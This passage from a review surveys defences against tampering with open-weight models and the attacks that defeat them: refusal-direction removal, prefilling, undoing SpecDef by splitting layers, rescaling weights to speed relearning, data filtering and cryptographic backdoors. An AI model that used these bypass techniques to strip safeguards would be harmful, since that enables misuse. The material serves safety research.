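### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM both aim to stop people from fine-tuning a model to do harm. This suits cases where a model would acquire dangerous abilities through fine-tuning, but models often have those abilities already and refuse to use them. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, therefore tried two well-known techniques that involve no fine-tuning. One removes the refusal direction from the weights, as Arditi and colleagues did. The other supplies the first few words of a compliant reply.

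The table shows how often an 8-billion-weight Llama model gave harmful answers to three sets of requests, before and after the edit.

| Requests | Refusal training only | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| Set 2 | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| Set 3 | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the model refuse more reliably, but the edit undid nearly all of that improvement. The edit raised the attack success rate against the two defences from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96% across models of different sizes. Supplying the first words was much less effective on the 8-billion-weight model, usually adding fewer than ten percentage points.

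TAR looks considerably stronger than SEAM here, but Kuo and colleagues elsewhere report success rates for the same attack of 68% on the second set and 77% on the third, well above the 33% shown here. The TAR model had also lost about 20 points on the MMLU exam. All these success rates somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because a request counted as answered if any one of 96 variants of the edit worked, but ten variants chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

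Kuo and colleagues then built their own defence, which simulates the edit during training. It reduced the edit's success on a small Gemma model from 93% to 49%, but the model began refusing 11% of harmless requests. The defence alone did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR on the Llama model reduced the success of fine-tuning from 77% with neither defence to 43%, and that of the edit from 99% to 67%. Adding each known attack to the training helps, but Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require removing the knowledge.

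### Making each training step smaller

Developers who cannot list every attack in advance might try to slow all fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues proved limits on this approach. They considered trapping the model at a point where further training cannot improve it, but such points are rare and finding them is computationally intractable. Starting the model far from any harmful version of itself also works poorly, because a pre-trained model is already close to most things it could learn. They had more success with the curvature of the loss surface.

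A small example shows why curvature slows training. Suppose a model's error depends on two weights, *u* and *v*:

error = ½(*c* *u*² + *v*²)

The best value of both weights is 0, and *c* is the curvature in the direction of *u*. With learning rate *η*, one step of plain training multiplies *u* by (1 − *ηc*) and *v* by (1 − *η*). If *ηc* is greater than 2, *u* overshoots 0 by more at each step and training diverges. A safe choice is *η* = 1/*c*. When *c* is 10, *v* shrinks by 10% per step and halves in about 7 steps. When *c* is 10,000, *v* shrinks by 0.01% per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve, although only the curvature in the direction of *u* has changed. Better training methods slow down less, which is why the theoretical minimum mentioned earlier grows only with the square root of the curvature.

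Rosati and colleagues call their way of raising the curvature SpecDef. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1:

output = *a* × *b* × input

SpecDef multiplies *b* by 10,000 and divides *a* by 10,000, which leaves the output unchanged. But if fine-tuning then shifts *a* by 0.001, the output changes by 10 times the input instead of 0.001 times the input. In this example, the curvature with respect to *a* has grown by a factor of 100 million.

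In a real model, SpecDef greatly increases how strongly some grids of weights stretch their input in certain directions, and inserts an extra layer beside each of these grids to cancel the effect. Even when Rosati and colleagues multiplied the stretching by a billion, scores on standard tests changed by no more than one point. The procedure took less than 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion weights.

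### How quickly defended models relearn

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with earlier defences on WMDP-Bio, which measures knowledge rather than refusals. They fine-tuned each model on biology until it scored over 60%, collapsed or reached 510 steps. The table gives most of their results for the lowest and highest learning rates they tried, which differ by a factor of 30. Percentages in brackets are final scores for models that had not reached 60% by step 510.

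| Model | Score at start | Steps, lowest learning rate | Steps, highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1 | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 510 (56%) | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | 510 (51%) | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 510 (44%) | 50 |
| NPO trained against disturbances | 28% | 510 (46%) | 63 |
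| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 66 |
| A different model with filtered training data | 41% | not tested | 126 |
| SpecDef, applied to the ELM model | 20% | collapsed by step 10 | collapsed by step 10 |

The two columns of steps show that TAR's resistance depends heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate its score has barely moved after 510 steps, but at the highest it lasts only 66. A researcher who tested only the lowest rate could honestly report that the defence worked very well, which helps explain why so many published defences have failed when other people attacked them.

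These figures are not values of *R*, the yardstick introduced earlier, because there is no comparable model that never knew the biology. The original Llama scored only 48% at the start, so reaching 60% takes some training even with all the knowledge in place. TAR had a real effect, making the attack about seven times longer by raising it from 10 steps to 66, but 66 steps is still very little work.

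SpecDef's figure of 10 means that the model broke, not that it learned biology in 10 steps. Rosati and colleagues count a model as broken when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has doubled. SpecDef also held up against three training algorithms that account for curvature, provided the curvature was high enough.

Adding too little curvature can make a model learn faster than adding none. On a 20-billion-weight model, the undefended version needed 580 steps at the lowest learning rate, while a version with mild SpecDef needed about 16. Increasing the curvature also makes the gradients larger, which speeds up learning as long as training remains stable. Rosati and colleagues used this effect to attack earlier defences.

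When SpecDef works, it blocks all fine-tuning, even harmless changes such as a hospital adapting the model to its own records.

### How to undo the defence

Anyone who recognises SpecDef can get around it. In the small example, a holder who notices that *a* and *b* cancel can multiply them to recover the original weight. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not try to disguise the change, because they could prove that a better disguise would not be enough.

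Their theorem concerns the largest stretching factor in the model, *M*. A holder can split each protected layer into *k* layers that do the same job together, and share the stretching equally among them. The largest factor then falls to

*M*^(1/*k*)

and a model with *n* layers needs at most (*k* − 1) × *n* extra ones. If *M* is a million, three layers in place of one bring it down to 100, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. Suppose the developer responds by raising *M* to a trillion. The holder then needs six layers instead of three. The developer has made the defence a million times stronger, and the holder's model has only doubled in size.

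Rosati and colleagues also argue that, in networks built from standard components, changing the weight grids is the only way to increase curvature without limit. This is why the theorem applies to other defences as well as SpecDef.

In one test of the theorem, only a single layer of Llama-3.1 was protected. At a stretching multiplier of 100,000, adding one layer was enough to make fine-tuning work again. It took two extra layers at a million and three at a billion. Protecting every layer made the attack require more computation. For a small model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the protected model about 4, 6 and then 10 times larger as the multiplier rose from 100,000 to 10 million. At 10 million, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

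Having to make a small model ten times larger is a minor nuisance for whoever holds it. It could matter more for a very large model such as Kimi K3, because few people can rent the hardware they would need. Rosati and colleagues expect the cost to deter only attackers with little money or skill, and suggest that special hardware and encryption might protect models better.

### Newer defences

Researchers have since tried to slow only harmful fine-tuning, so that people can still adapt the model for ordinary work. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues that curvature is half of what such a defence needs. A standard result explains the other half. When curvature limits the learning rate, one well-chosen training step is guaranteed to lower the loss by at least

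(gradient length)² ÷ (2 × curvature)

With a curvature of 10,000, the guaranteed improvement per step is 0.5 when the gradient has length 100, but only 0.00005 when it has length 1. The paper's method, BECON, therefore aims for a plateau, a region around the released weights where the gradients for harmful training are small. The paper reports that BECON makes models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning while leaving them largely able to learn harmless tasks. This answers the complaint that SpecDef blocks harmless training too, but an attacker who trains for long enough may reach the edge of the plateau.

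*Gradient Immunity* (2026) tries to block the training signal from harmful examples. If the model contains a layer through which these examples produce no gradient, it learns nothing from training on them. Harmless fine-tuning left the separation between harmful and safe examples largely intact. According to the paper, the block has to catch every harmful example, because any that get through can start to undo it. Anyone who has downloaded the model can also alter the blocking layer.

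The most direct reply to the charge that defences train against feeble attackers is PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It simulates much longer attacks than most earlier methods. The obstacle had been cost. A developer who simulates a fresh 300-step attack for each of 1,000 training steps has to run 300,000 attack steps. PATCHER runs one attack, records the total shift in the weights, *δ*, and reuses it for all 1,000 steps:

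*L* = *α* *S*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*) *S*(*θ*)

Here *S* is the loss on safe replies to harmful requests, so the model learns to refuse both with and without the shift. After 1,000 steps the developer simulates a new attack, and the cycle runs 15 times. The training takes a little over twice as long as ordinary refusal training. Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection, and the results improved quickly up to 300 steps before levelling off.

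PATCHER's inventors tested it on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, which they fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems. On three sets of harmful requests, the protected model gave harmful answers 18%, 18% and 27% of the time, compared with 56%, 39% and 59% for ordinary refusal training. The protection did not weaken when they fine-tuned for more steps on the same examples. Zloczower and colleagues found other defences inadequate against this longer training.

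However, the attack in that test used harmful examples similar to those in PATCHER's training. When the harmful examples came from a different source, the PATCHER-trained model answered 71% of the first set of requests, compared with 76% for ordinary refusal training. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, PATCHER lowered the rate of answers from 91% to 56%.

PATCHER's inventors also tested it against attacks adapted to its design, which few others have done so thoroughly. Changing the training algorithm raised the average rate of harmful answers from about 21% to 45%, and a higher learning rate raised it above 60%. They suggest adding more kinds of attack to the training. All of the adapted attacks used fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether PATCHER would withstand an edit like the one that defeated SEAM.

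## Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistance training all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous subject. Data filtering keeps the subject out of the training text. In the toy model, this leaves the gate open but with no dangerous knowledge behind it.

This also changes what we can learn from *R*, the measure of how hard the knowledge is to recover. A perfectly filtered model is the kind of model *R* uses as its baseline, so its *R* is 1 by definition, however easily someone could teach it the subject. For a filtered model, it is more useful to ask what the filter missed and how hard it would be to teach the model the material the filter removed.

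Developers have to choose a filter before the most expensive phase of training. If the filter is poor, they may discover this only at the end of a long run, as Casper and colleagues point out, and may have to train the model again.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of this idea. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion tokens came from the web, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and questions with answers. The models differed only in what the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

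The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers that experts had labelled as close to dangerous subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the web text, passed. A small language model trained as a classifier then read the rest and decided which to reject. Because so few documents reached this compute-heavy stage, even the fullest version of the filter added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

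The researchers compared two main versions of the filter. The "strong" filter rejected every document with two or more of the terms, without using the classifier, and removed 8.42% of documents from the first phase and 9.36% from the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text, so every model trained on the same amount.

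On a labelled test set, the keyword search found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was relevant. That share was probably much lower on the open web, where such documents are rare. A version that used the classifier throughout, with a less cautious threshold, removed under 1% of the first-phase documents.

The table shows the models' scores on the two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio described earlier and on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. Guessing scores 25% on all three.

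| Model | WMDP-Bio, guessable questions removed | WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the models could not compare the answers side by side, those trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing. The weak filter achieved this with almost no loss of general knowledge.

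O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filter had merely removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They gave an unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one about 99,000 practice questions, none of which contained the flagged terms. Both models gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them remained.

But even the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge. By the formula for *k*, its score of 43% means that it knew about 24% of the answers, and the filter cut this to between 12% and 14%. Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, which trained on far more text, scored 65% on the same questions. A model that learns more from each document might also learn more from the few that a filter misses, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models will need stricter filtering.

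### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on 24,453 labelled papers, which were very good material because they came from the same collection as the test's questions. They went through the papers twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. None of the ten earlier studies they compared had run more than 3,000 steps.

The filtered models learned some of the biology but remained noticeably worse at it than the unfiltered model. An unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking returned to its original performance after a little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

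The researchers also fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores stayed the same. This is the best evidence that filtering is fundamentally different from unlearning, because training on unrelated text can restore access to hidden knowledge but can't teach virology to a model that never learned any.

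The filtered models' scores rose with fine-tuning, so Casper went too far in saying, in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025), that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The paper says that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50. They describe the 10,000 steps as enough to restore what filtering had removed, but O'Brien and colleagues report that a gap remained. The attack used about 0.06% as much text as the model's original training.

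A filtered model's main protection is therefore the difficulty of finding the right text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good fine-tuning material could require expert help and cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps more for a subject that is actually dangerous. They base this on the cost of creating WMDP. But the papers they used in their attack were already published, and much of the experts' work was selecting them. The protection is probably weaker for knowledge in the open literature than for knowledge that few people have written down. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents their filter removed.

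### Teaching the model false facts

If leaving out dangerous knowledge helps, teaching the model falsehoods might help more, because an attacker would have to correct them first. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the labelled papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the dangerous material with garbled school biology. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of training.

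The false papers slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but otherwise gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. They often raised the filtered models' scores, which surprised the researchers because false statements should not teach a model correct biology.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest two reasons. The false papers may have made the models familiar with the vocabulary, which helps them guess answers. The AI model that produced the false papers also rewrote each one separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn. A more coherent set of false papers might work better, but nobody has shown this at a similar scale.

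### Supplying the answer in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given to it in a prompt. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of 1,000 biology papers. The filtered model scored close to chance without the summaries, but when given the relevant summary, it did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

Adding one term to the toy model shows what happened:

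answer = gate × (stored knowledge + supplied knowledge)

Even if filtering leaves a model with none of the dangerous knowledge, a document in the prompt can supply much of it. Circuit breaking can stop the model from using the document to answer, and in the experiment, filtered models with circuit breaking did resist answering from the summaries. But fine-tuning can undo this protection. None of the models, whatever their combination of defences, withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

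O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document for the model could also read it without the model. This argument is fair when the answer is a single fact in a summary, but less convincing when a task requires combining many papers, because a model could save a novice much of that work. If the model can search for documents itself, the novice also doesn't need to know which ones to supply. Filtering may therefore protect less as models get better at research, even if the filter catches every document.

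### Making a filtered model learn faster

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenges the fine-tuning results. Rosati also led the work on SpecDef, the defence that slows fine-tuning by rescaling weights. The paper uses a similar kind of rescaling to attack a filtered model.

Take the earlier case of two weights, *a* and *b*, that multiply the same input. If *g* is the rate at which the error changes with their product, one small step of fine-tuning with learning rate *η* changes the product by about

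−*η* *g* (*a*² + *b*²)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the bracket equals 2. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1/4, the product is still 1 and the model gives the same outputs, but the bracket equals about 16. The second version learns eight times as fast. Someone could slow its learning by turning it back into the first version.

Large language models contain many pairs of weight grids that work like this. Rosati and colleagues rescaled such pairs in two *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. Rescaling requires no training or data and leaves the model's answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and tested them on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives medians.

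| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the other 100 | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn fast | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. It also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had read all the documents that the filter removed. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model appeared resistant because of how its weights happened to be scaled. They think filtering may add little or no resistance once researchers account for the scaling.

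The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but never tried to speed up the unfiltered one. An attacker would look for the fastest version of whichever model they had, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. On new questions, the sped-up filtered model still scored six points below the ordinary unfiltered one. With only 100 questions, that difference could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show whether a gap remains.

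The attack also trained the models on test questions for 293 updates, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' attack used papers and lasted 10,000 updates. The questions came from the full WMDP-Bio test, on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The ordinary filtered model scored about the same on new questions, so some of what the models learned may have been tricks of this kind.

Even so, the result weakens the case for filtering. A holder can rescale the weights before an attack with almost no effort, and O'Brien and colleagues' figures do not cover this case. Their filtered models may have resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning partly because of how their weights happened to be scaled. Fine-tuning both models on the papers, with the weights scaled in many different ways, would show how much of the resistance comes from the missing documents.

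### Zero information and fast recovery

Rosati and colleagues also prove mathematically, without relying on these runs, that a model's meeting Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal does not guarantee that it will be slow to relearn the missing facts. That definition requires that nobody could work out the facts from the weights.

Their simplest example is a model with one weight, *a*. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is the same as the input, and the model's answer is *a* × *x*. The developer releases the model with *a* = 0, so it always answers 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its error is

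½(*a* − 1)²

At *a* = 0, the stored information is zero and the slope of this error is −1. A single training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model is then right every time.

A model that had never known the answer would also need one step, so *R* is 1 here. The developer did remove the knowledge, but this model could learn the task so easily that removal gave no protection. This is an extreme case of model D in the earlier table, where removal was thorough but teaching took little training. A body of separate facts is different, because a model that knows how to read about viruses still can't tell from that which of many possible facts is true. The example is most worrying for abilities that a model could mostly work out from what it already knows.

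Another one-weight model shows that recovery can be slow even when all the information is still there. The weight starts at 0. Training uses one harmful example, whose correct answer is either 1 or −1, and many safe examples, whose correct answer is 0. Every update moves the weight halfway towards the correct answer.

If the harmful example comes last and its answer is 1, the weight ends at 0.5. If ten safe examples follow it, each halves the weight, which ends at about 0.0005. Anyone who reads the weight can still tell from its sign whether the answer was 1 or −1, so both models contain the same information. Suppose a holder then fine-tunes each model on the harmful example, moving the weight a tenth of the remaining distance at every step. The first model's error falls to 0.1 in two steps, and the second's takes eight.

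Rosati and colleagues saw a similar trend in a language model with 160 million weights. The later in training they placed the material to be recovered, the faster the model tended to relearn it. So the speed of relearning does not prove whether a filter caught everything or left some of the knowledge in the model.

They present this as a limit on what developers can guarantee, and say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful. A guarantee would also have to cover how fast the model can learn under every attack that someone with a copy might try.

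### Finer filters

Other studies have tested how precisely a filter can separate dangerous text from useful text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the score fell from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop.

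This is a small effect on a model that knew little to begin with. Anthropic's researchers also left fine-tuning to later work, so their study doesn't show how a filtered model would hold up if someone downloaded and fine-tuned it. The study's most useful lesson is that a developer cannot judge a filter without training a model on the filtered data. The classifier that did best on test documents written by an AI model needed too much compute to run on everything, so the researchers used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. That combination failed to reduce the trained model's dangerous knowledge. Real web pages evidently differ from the AI-written test documents.

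Filtering does not always work. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter that OpenAI used for its open-weight gpt-oss models was ineffective. They add that developers often don't report how much they filtered, which makes it hard to find out why one filter works and another does not.

Dangerous passages can appear in otherwise harmless documents. A filter that judges whole documents must either leave these passages in or discard the harmless text around them too. A model can learn from passages that are left in, much as OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

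In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. One method kept the unwanted tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

An unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less computing to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights. When whole documents were filtered instead, the factor was about 30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The largest token-filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

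The factor of 7,000 probably overstates the method's advantage. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that measuring how well a model predicts medical words favours a method that stops the model from learning to predict them. The measure also doesn't show how much a holder would have to spend on fine-tuning. They tested fine-tuning separately and found their filtered models ten times as resistant to it as models treated with a leading unlearning method, a much smaller advantage.

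Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, despite worries that a model ignorant of a subject could not recognise requests it should refuse. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training.

### Filtering in biological models

Some open-weight models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein language model, for example, is trained on proteins written as strings of letters and learns to fill in missing letters. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of several biological models have left viral data out of training as a precaution.

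Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with viral proteins either included or filtered out. They measured how well each model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without filtering, but only 0.071 higher with it. On other proteins, the difference was about 0.23 either way. Filtering therefore selectively weakened predictions about viral proteins, and did so more in larger models.

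The filtering was also cheap to undo. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins left out of their training data until they matched the unfiltered models at filling in missing letters in protein sequences. At the computing prices the paper assumed, this cost about $1 for a model with 150 million weights, about $14 for one with 650 million, and between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion.

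The attack costs more on larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become a real obstacle to attacking much larger ones. From 650 million to 3 billion weights, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, a protein model would need more than a trillion weights before the attack cost $30,000. This crude projection suggests that size alone will not protect biological models soon.

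These figures leave out the effort of finding the missing data, which is small for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. That is the main difference from *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues hoped good material would be scarce. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

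Earlier work on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, supports the same conclusion. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on viral sequences to test the filter. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to prevent, but nobody can tell how much of the lost ability it restored without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly recovered excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a simple probe could find signs of worrying abilities in a filtered model before any fine-tuning. Undoing such a filter may no longer require much expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*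 describes a non-expert in biology who did it in a weekend with an AI coding agent.

Maiwald and colleagues found, encouragingly, that excluding only some families of viruses from the training data made the models worse mainly at those families. This also means that the models had to see data from a family to become good at it. Restricting access to a small set of dangerous sequences might therefore protect better than filtering alone, because someone who downloaded the model would not have those sequences to fine-tune it on.

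### Keeping the knowledge in removable weights

Filtering out a subject removes its legitimate uses as well as the dangerous ones. A developer who wants a virology model for trusted laboratories and a safe one for the public would have to train two models. One family of methods is meant to produce both models from a single training run by storing what is learned about each subject in separate weights.

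The first of these, gradient routing, dates from 2024. It controls which weights each document can change, so that text about viruses mostly changes weights set aside for viruses. A later version, selective gradient masking, does the same while keeping separate training settings for each set of weights. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, combine these ideas in a method called GRAM. They add small modules to every layer of a model:

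output = core + *m*₁ × module 1 + *m*₂ × module 2 + …

Each *m* is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. Ordinary text mainly trains the core. Virology text always trains the virology module, which is on for that text, but trains the core only some of the time. Training the core on all of the virology text would leave more virology knowledge in the model after the module is removed, while training it on none would make the complete model worse at virology.

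The developer of an open-weight model has to delete the module's weights from the file before releasing it. If the weights are included with *m* set to 0, anyone who has the file can change *m* and turn the module back on.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights, using modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Removing a module reduced the model's ability in that subject about as much as filtering would have, and the remaining model was almost as good at everything else as one trained on all the data. With four modules, one training run replaced the training of five separate filtered models. The results were similar for models of up to 5 billion weights.

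GRAM has another advantage over filtering when some dangerous documents are unlabelled, since a filter lets those through to the whole model. In Roland and colleagues' tests with partly labelled data, GRAM removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering did. This could matter a great deal because no developer can label billions of web pages perfectly.

After fine-tuning, the models without a module resisted relearning about as well as filtered models and much better than models treated with unlearning. But the attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of the number used against *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues chose it to represent an attacker with limited resources, and they expect more fine-tuning to restore some of the ability. Since GRAM imitates filtering, it probably shares filtering's weaknesses, including vulnerability to supplied documents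 and rescaled weights.

### Facts and skills

Filtering has worked best on technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic and generally harmful text, which sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They tested a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on text filtered this way and found that it resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart and was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

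They suggest that the difference is how much precise information a behaviour requires. A model can be abusive, or try to help with a crime, without any unusual knowledge. It can learn the general style from a few examples and fill in the rest from ordinary language. But it can give a particular laboratory result only if it was trained on a document that contains it, and relatively few documents do. This explanation fits the results so far, though the models in these tests were small.

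Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only, and it also got better at predicting mutations in viral ones. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap that filtering had opened, although an unfiltered model fine-tuned on the same data still scored higher. The filter had evidently removed some general skill that the model could learn from permitted data.

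Casper and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider range of studies. Filtering seems to work for whole areas of science or engineering, but less well for simple tendencies and some narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether filtering can separate closely linked abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

Hacking is probably the hardest ability to keep out of a model. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code, understanding what it does and testing what happens when something goes wrong, all of which a programmer also does when fixing bugs. A developer could filter out descriptions of known attacks, but filtering out these shared skills would make the model useless for programming. The results for GRAM's cybersecurity module do not show whether hacking ability can be separated from programming skill, because the module learned from research papers, and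 Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could break into computer systems.

Making a biological weapon may depend heavily on specific facts, but it also requires planning, troubleshooting and interpreting results, which a model can learn from harmless science. A developer cannot filter out the documents that teach these skills without making the model less useful to ordinary biologists. Leaving documents out of the training data is therefore less effective against dangers that rely heavily on such skills.

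## Whether cryptography could lock knowledge inside the file

Filtering out a dangerous subject also removes the subject's legitimate uses, but developers who leave it in have no reliable way to hide it. Encryption suggests another option. People routinely store encrypted files on computers they do not control, because the files are useless without a key. If a developer could encrypt part of a model in the same way, the knowledge could stay in the file but be out of reach for anyone without the key.

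### A behaviour that nobody can trigger without the key

The best evidence that cryptography could lock knowledge inside the file comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Someone who has the weights can often find the trigger by checking which changes to the input make the behaviour more likely. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) uses cryptography to build a backdoor that defeats this search in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Even someone who can see every weight cannot activate the backdoor without the key.

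The principle is the same as in ordinary encryption. Suppose the secret is 7391 and the key is 2846. Adding them digit by digit, without carrying, gives 9137, and only that number goes into the file. Anyone with the key can subtract it in the same way to get 7391 back, but someone without it learns nothing about the secret, because every four-digit number is still possible. If the key were 9137, for example, the secret would be 0000.

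In this example the key is as long as the secret. Practical encryption protects a long secret with a short key, so in principle a holder could try every key. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying a trillion of them per second would take about 10^19 years. This assumes nobody finds a shortcut, and no one has proved that any practical cipher lacks one.

Fine-tuning doesn't help break a modern cipher either. It works by following small improvements in the answer, like those produced by slightly opening the gate in the single-gate toy model. A modern cipher produces no such improvements, because a key with one wrong digit gives output as useless as a key with every digit wrong.

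Draguns and colleagues report that their backdoors withstood leading methods of countering them. They do not claim that the backdoors are completely undetectable to someone with the weights, so an inspector might notice that something is there without being able to unlock it. Their result is enough to refute the strong version of the argument, that a published file can never keep anything from its holder.

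Cryptography does not yet help a developer much. A backdoor is a small behaviour that somebody designs to be hidden, whereas a model's knowledge of virology comes from training and is spread over weights that the model has to use whenever it answers a question.

### The problem of the key

A computer cannot run the model while its weights are encrypted. To answer a biologist's question about viruses, the computer must first decrypt them with the key.

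If the developer puts the decryption key in the file, anyone who has the file can find the key, or run the model and copy the decrypted weights from memory. If the developer keeps the key, nobody who downloads the model can use the knowledge, so the developer could have protected it just as well by leaving it out, for example by deleting a GRAM module before release.

Withholding the key from the public makes more sense if a few trusted people receive it. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues built models that work this way in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026). Their key is a list of swaps between parts of the model, affecting about 5% of the weights. The file works as an ordinary language model until someone with the key makes the swaps, which turn the same weights into a second model.

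The researchers trained both arrangements together from the start, because rearranging a finished model would wreck it. This joint training can take as little as 5% more computing than ordinary pre-training. They then trained only the movable 5% on private data, using the keyed arrangement, and penalized any change in the public model's answers.

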